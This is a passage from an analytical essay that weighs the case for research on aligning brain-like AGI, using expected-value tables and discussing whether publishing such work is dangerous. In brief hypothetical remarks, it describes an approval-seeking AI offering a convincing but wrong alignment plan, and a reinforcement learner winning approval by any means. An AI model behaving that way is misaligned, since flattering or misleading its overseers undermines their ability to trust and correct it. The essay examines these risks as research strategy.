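| An agent driven by a designed reward | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Today's models | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The 0.3 for reward design is a guess, and Byrnes's views imply it should be low. He argues that his warnings mostly don't apply to language models, because these models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing and little from reinforcement learning. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes 99 per cent of a language model's behaviour to imitation. If he is wrong about that, or if developers keep adding reinforcement learning, his work on rewards becomes more useful for the systems he expects to plateau.

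### How few people work on it

A low probability can still justify working on something if hardly anyone else does. Suppose the good a group of researchers does grows with the logarithm of its size, a common way to model diminishing returns. If *p* is the chance that the premise holds, *v* is the value of the work if it does, and *n* is the number of people already at work, one more person adds

$$\frac{p\,v}{n}$$

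*Foom & Doom 1*, which Byrnes published in June 2025, estimates that probably more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Take 95 people out of every 100 as working on language models and 5 on brain-like AGI, and set *v* to 1 for both:

| Probability of brain-like AGI | One more person on brain-like AGI | One more person on language models | Ratio |
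|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.0053 | 19 |
| 0.39 | 0.078 | 0.0064 | 12 |
| 0.19 | 0.038 | 0.0085 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 1 |

By this estimate, the hearing record and the progress of language models remove about three-quarters of the advantage of working on brain-like AGI, leaving an advantage of 4.5 to 1. The advantage would disappear if the probability of brain-like AGI were only 5 per cent, the share of researchers the calculation counts as already working on it. The true share is smaller, because not everyone in that 5 per cent works on brains.

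The weak point is *v*. Byrnes can't run experiments on brain-like AGI because it doesn't exist yet, whereas researchers who favour work on current systems can test their ideas and learn from their mistakes. He admits that he finds neuroscience much easier than alignment, partly because neuroscience has plenty of experimental evidence and the alignment of brain-like AGI has almost none. If an hour of his kind of work achieves less than about a fifth as much as an hour on language models, the advantage at 0.19 disappears. A field can also have few researchers because nobody sees how to make progress in it, and then adding people doesn't help much.

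Even so, the calculation supports having some people work on the problem, perhaps considerably more than now, but not moving most of the field to it. Each person who joins reduces the advantage for the next one, and at a probability of 0.19 the advantage disappears once 19% of the field works on brain-like AGI.

### If language models get there first

Some people think AGI already exists. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's Jensen Huang saying in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying of the same model, GPT-6 Astra, that he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI. Byrnes sets a much higher bar. His example in 2025 was an AI that could start a company and grow it to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no human help. He expected that language models would never do this, even with further training and better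 software around them, although he said he might be wrong and that everyone would find out fairly soon.

People who expect AGI to come from language models can argue that Byrnes's work will then have been pointless. Byrnes thinks language models will only be a useful tool for discovering the brain's algorithm, like a search engine. Even if they discover it alone, he considers the period before the discovery the lesser problem, and plenty of people already work on it. He focuses on what happens after the discovery.

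This reply has become stronger since he made it, though partly for reasons that count against his forecast. He explained how a simple algorithm could go undiscovered for decades by comparing it with the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. If AI can find a proof that people missed for so long, it may also find a learning algorithm that they have missed, and systems built on language models may bring about brain-like AGI.

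Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that general models go on to build a brain-like successor and that work done now still helps. That adds 0.81 × 0.2, or 0.16, to the 0.19, which nearly doubles the value of the brain-specific work.

One chance in five may be too high. AI systems that could discover the algorithm could probably also work on its reward function, and would do in days what takes Byrnes a year. But an alignment plan is much harder to check than a new algorithm, which either performs better or doesn't. Byrnes points out that experts constantly disagree about such plans, so some must have accepted wrong ones, and an AI that tries to please its users could supply a convincing wrong one. Automated research could then make systems more powerful faster than it makes them safe. People would need some understanding of their own to judge the AI's proposals, and work done in advance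 is one way to get it.

There is still a strong case for aligning current systems first. If the models that automate research have bad motives, nobody may get the chance to align their successors. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become surprisingly capable while still behaving in a friendly way. Byrnes isn't reassured, because he attributes the friendliness to imitation of people and expects a system that gets its behaviour from rewards to lack it. His argument is reasonable, but it concerns a different kind of machine, and the friendliness is still some evidence about the motives of the models now speeding up AI research.

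Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level brain-like AGI from scratch, and that between zero and 30 person-years of work would take the technology from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. If so, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and governments could hardly keep track of them. Nothing in the hearing record shows savings on that scale. TDANet and Intel's sigma-delta network cut computation by roughly ten to twenty times compared with particular rivals, but only for running a network, not for training it. Neither copied the cortex's learning algorithm, though, so they are weak evidence against him.

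### Whether publishing is dangerous

Research that makes brain-like AGI safer may also help somebody build it. Byrnes thinks researchers who experiment with small models and publish what they find are doing the most dangerous work in AI. He says most groups working towards brain-like AI are committed to releasing their ideas and code, and he complains that they often describe the work in safety terms such as "robustness" and "controllability". The Astera Institute, which has paid for his research since 2022, also employs a team trying to build brain-like AGI, and he writes that not everyone on that team shares his view of the risk of extinction.

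The hearing record seems to reduce this worry only for research on the ear. Lyon, Seneff and many others published detailed models of the ear for decades, and hardly any of that work reached the leading recognisers, so a new paper on the cochlea is unlikely to bring AGI closer. The record isn't evidence about a paper on how the cortex learns, because nobody put that kind of learning into a leading hearing system.

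A lower probability of brain-like AGI doesn't automatically make publishing a better idea either. Let *b* be the safety benefit of a paper if AGI is brain-like, *h* the harm it does in that case by speeding up development, and *b′* its benefit if AGI comes from general models. The net value of publishing is

$$p\,(b-h)+(1-p)\,b'$$

If the paper is useful only for brain-like AGI, *b′* is zero. A smaller *p* then shrinks the benefit and the harm in proportion, so the net value keeps its sign, and a paper that was a bad idea to publish at *p* = 0.50 is still a bad idea at 0.19. If the paper also helps with today's models, a smaller *p* can change whether it is worth publishing. With *b* = 1, *h* = 1.2 and *b′* = 0.3, the net value rises from 0.05 at *p* = 0.50 to about 0.2 at *p* = 0.19.

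In practice this favours publishing work on rewards and social drives, because it does little to help a builder make a system more capable. It gives less support to scaling up a brain-inspired architecture for the sake of safety. That work would either produce a more capable system of the kind Byrnes fears, or fail and bring little safety benefit to justify the risk.

### Whether a poor record on capability predicts a poor record on safety

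Knowledge of the ear helped machine hearing most where data were scarce. Alignment also lacks data, because nobody has a collection of correct answers for how a superintelligent machine should behave in situations that have never arisen. By that standard, alignment is a better candidate for borrowing from neuroscience than speech recognition was.

MP3 is a closer comparison, because its engineers had to account for the limits of hearing much as alignment researchers have to account for people's values. The comparison is less encouraging for neuroscientists, though, because MP3 relied on tests of listeners and not on the physiology of hearing. Developers of language models already ask people which answers they prefer and train on the replies, and that may teach a general model all it needs to know about human values. Byrnes would say this isn't enough for a reinforcement learner, which would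 learn to win approval by whatever means worked.

Borrowing from neuroscience can also improve a safety property without improving ordinary performance. In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of image classifiers. The classifiers became harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures but slightly less accurate on normal ones, so someone who judged the idea only by accuracy would have rejected it. A good part of the gain in robustness came from random noise that the model adds to its responses, which an engineer could have thought of without studying the brain.

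The hearing record gives Byrnes reason for caution. Detailed copies of the cochlea disappointed even though physiologists had measured it closely, and nobody has measured the circuits behind compassion nearly as well. Those circuits also lie in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he is less sure that simple explanations exist. His safety plan therefore requires understanding parts of the brain that may be harder to explain, while capability researchers need to understand only the cortex.

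Byrnes has at least found a way to test part of his theory before any AGI exists. He thinks much of the difference in people's temperaments comes from innate drives that are stronger in some people than in others, and he next plans to check this against the large literature on personality. If varying the strength of a few drives can't reproduce the patterns psychologists have already measured, his sketch of the human reward function is wrong or badly incomplete.
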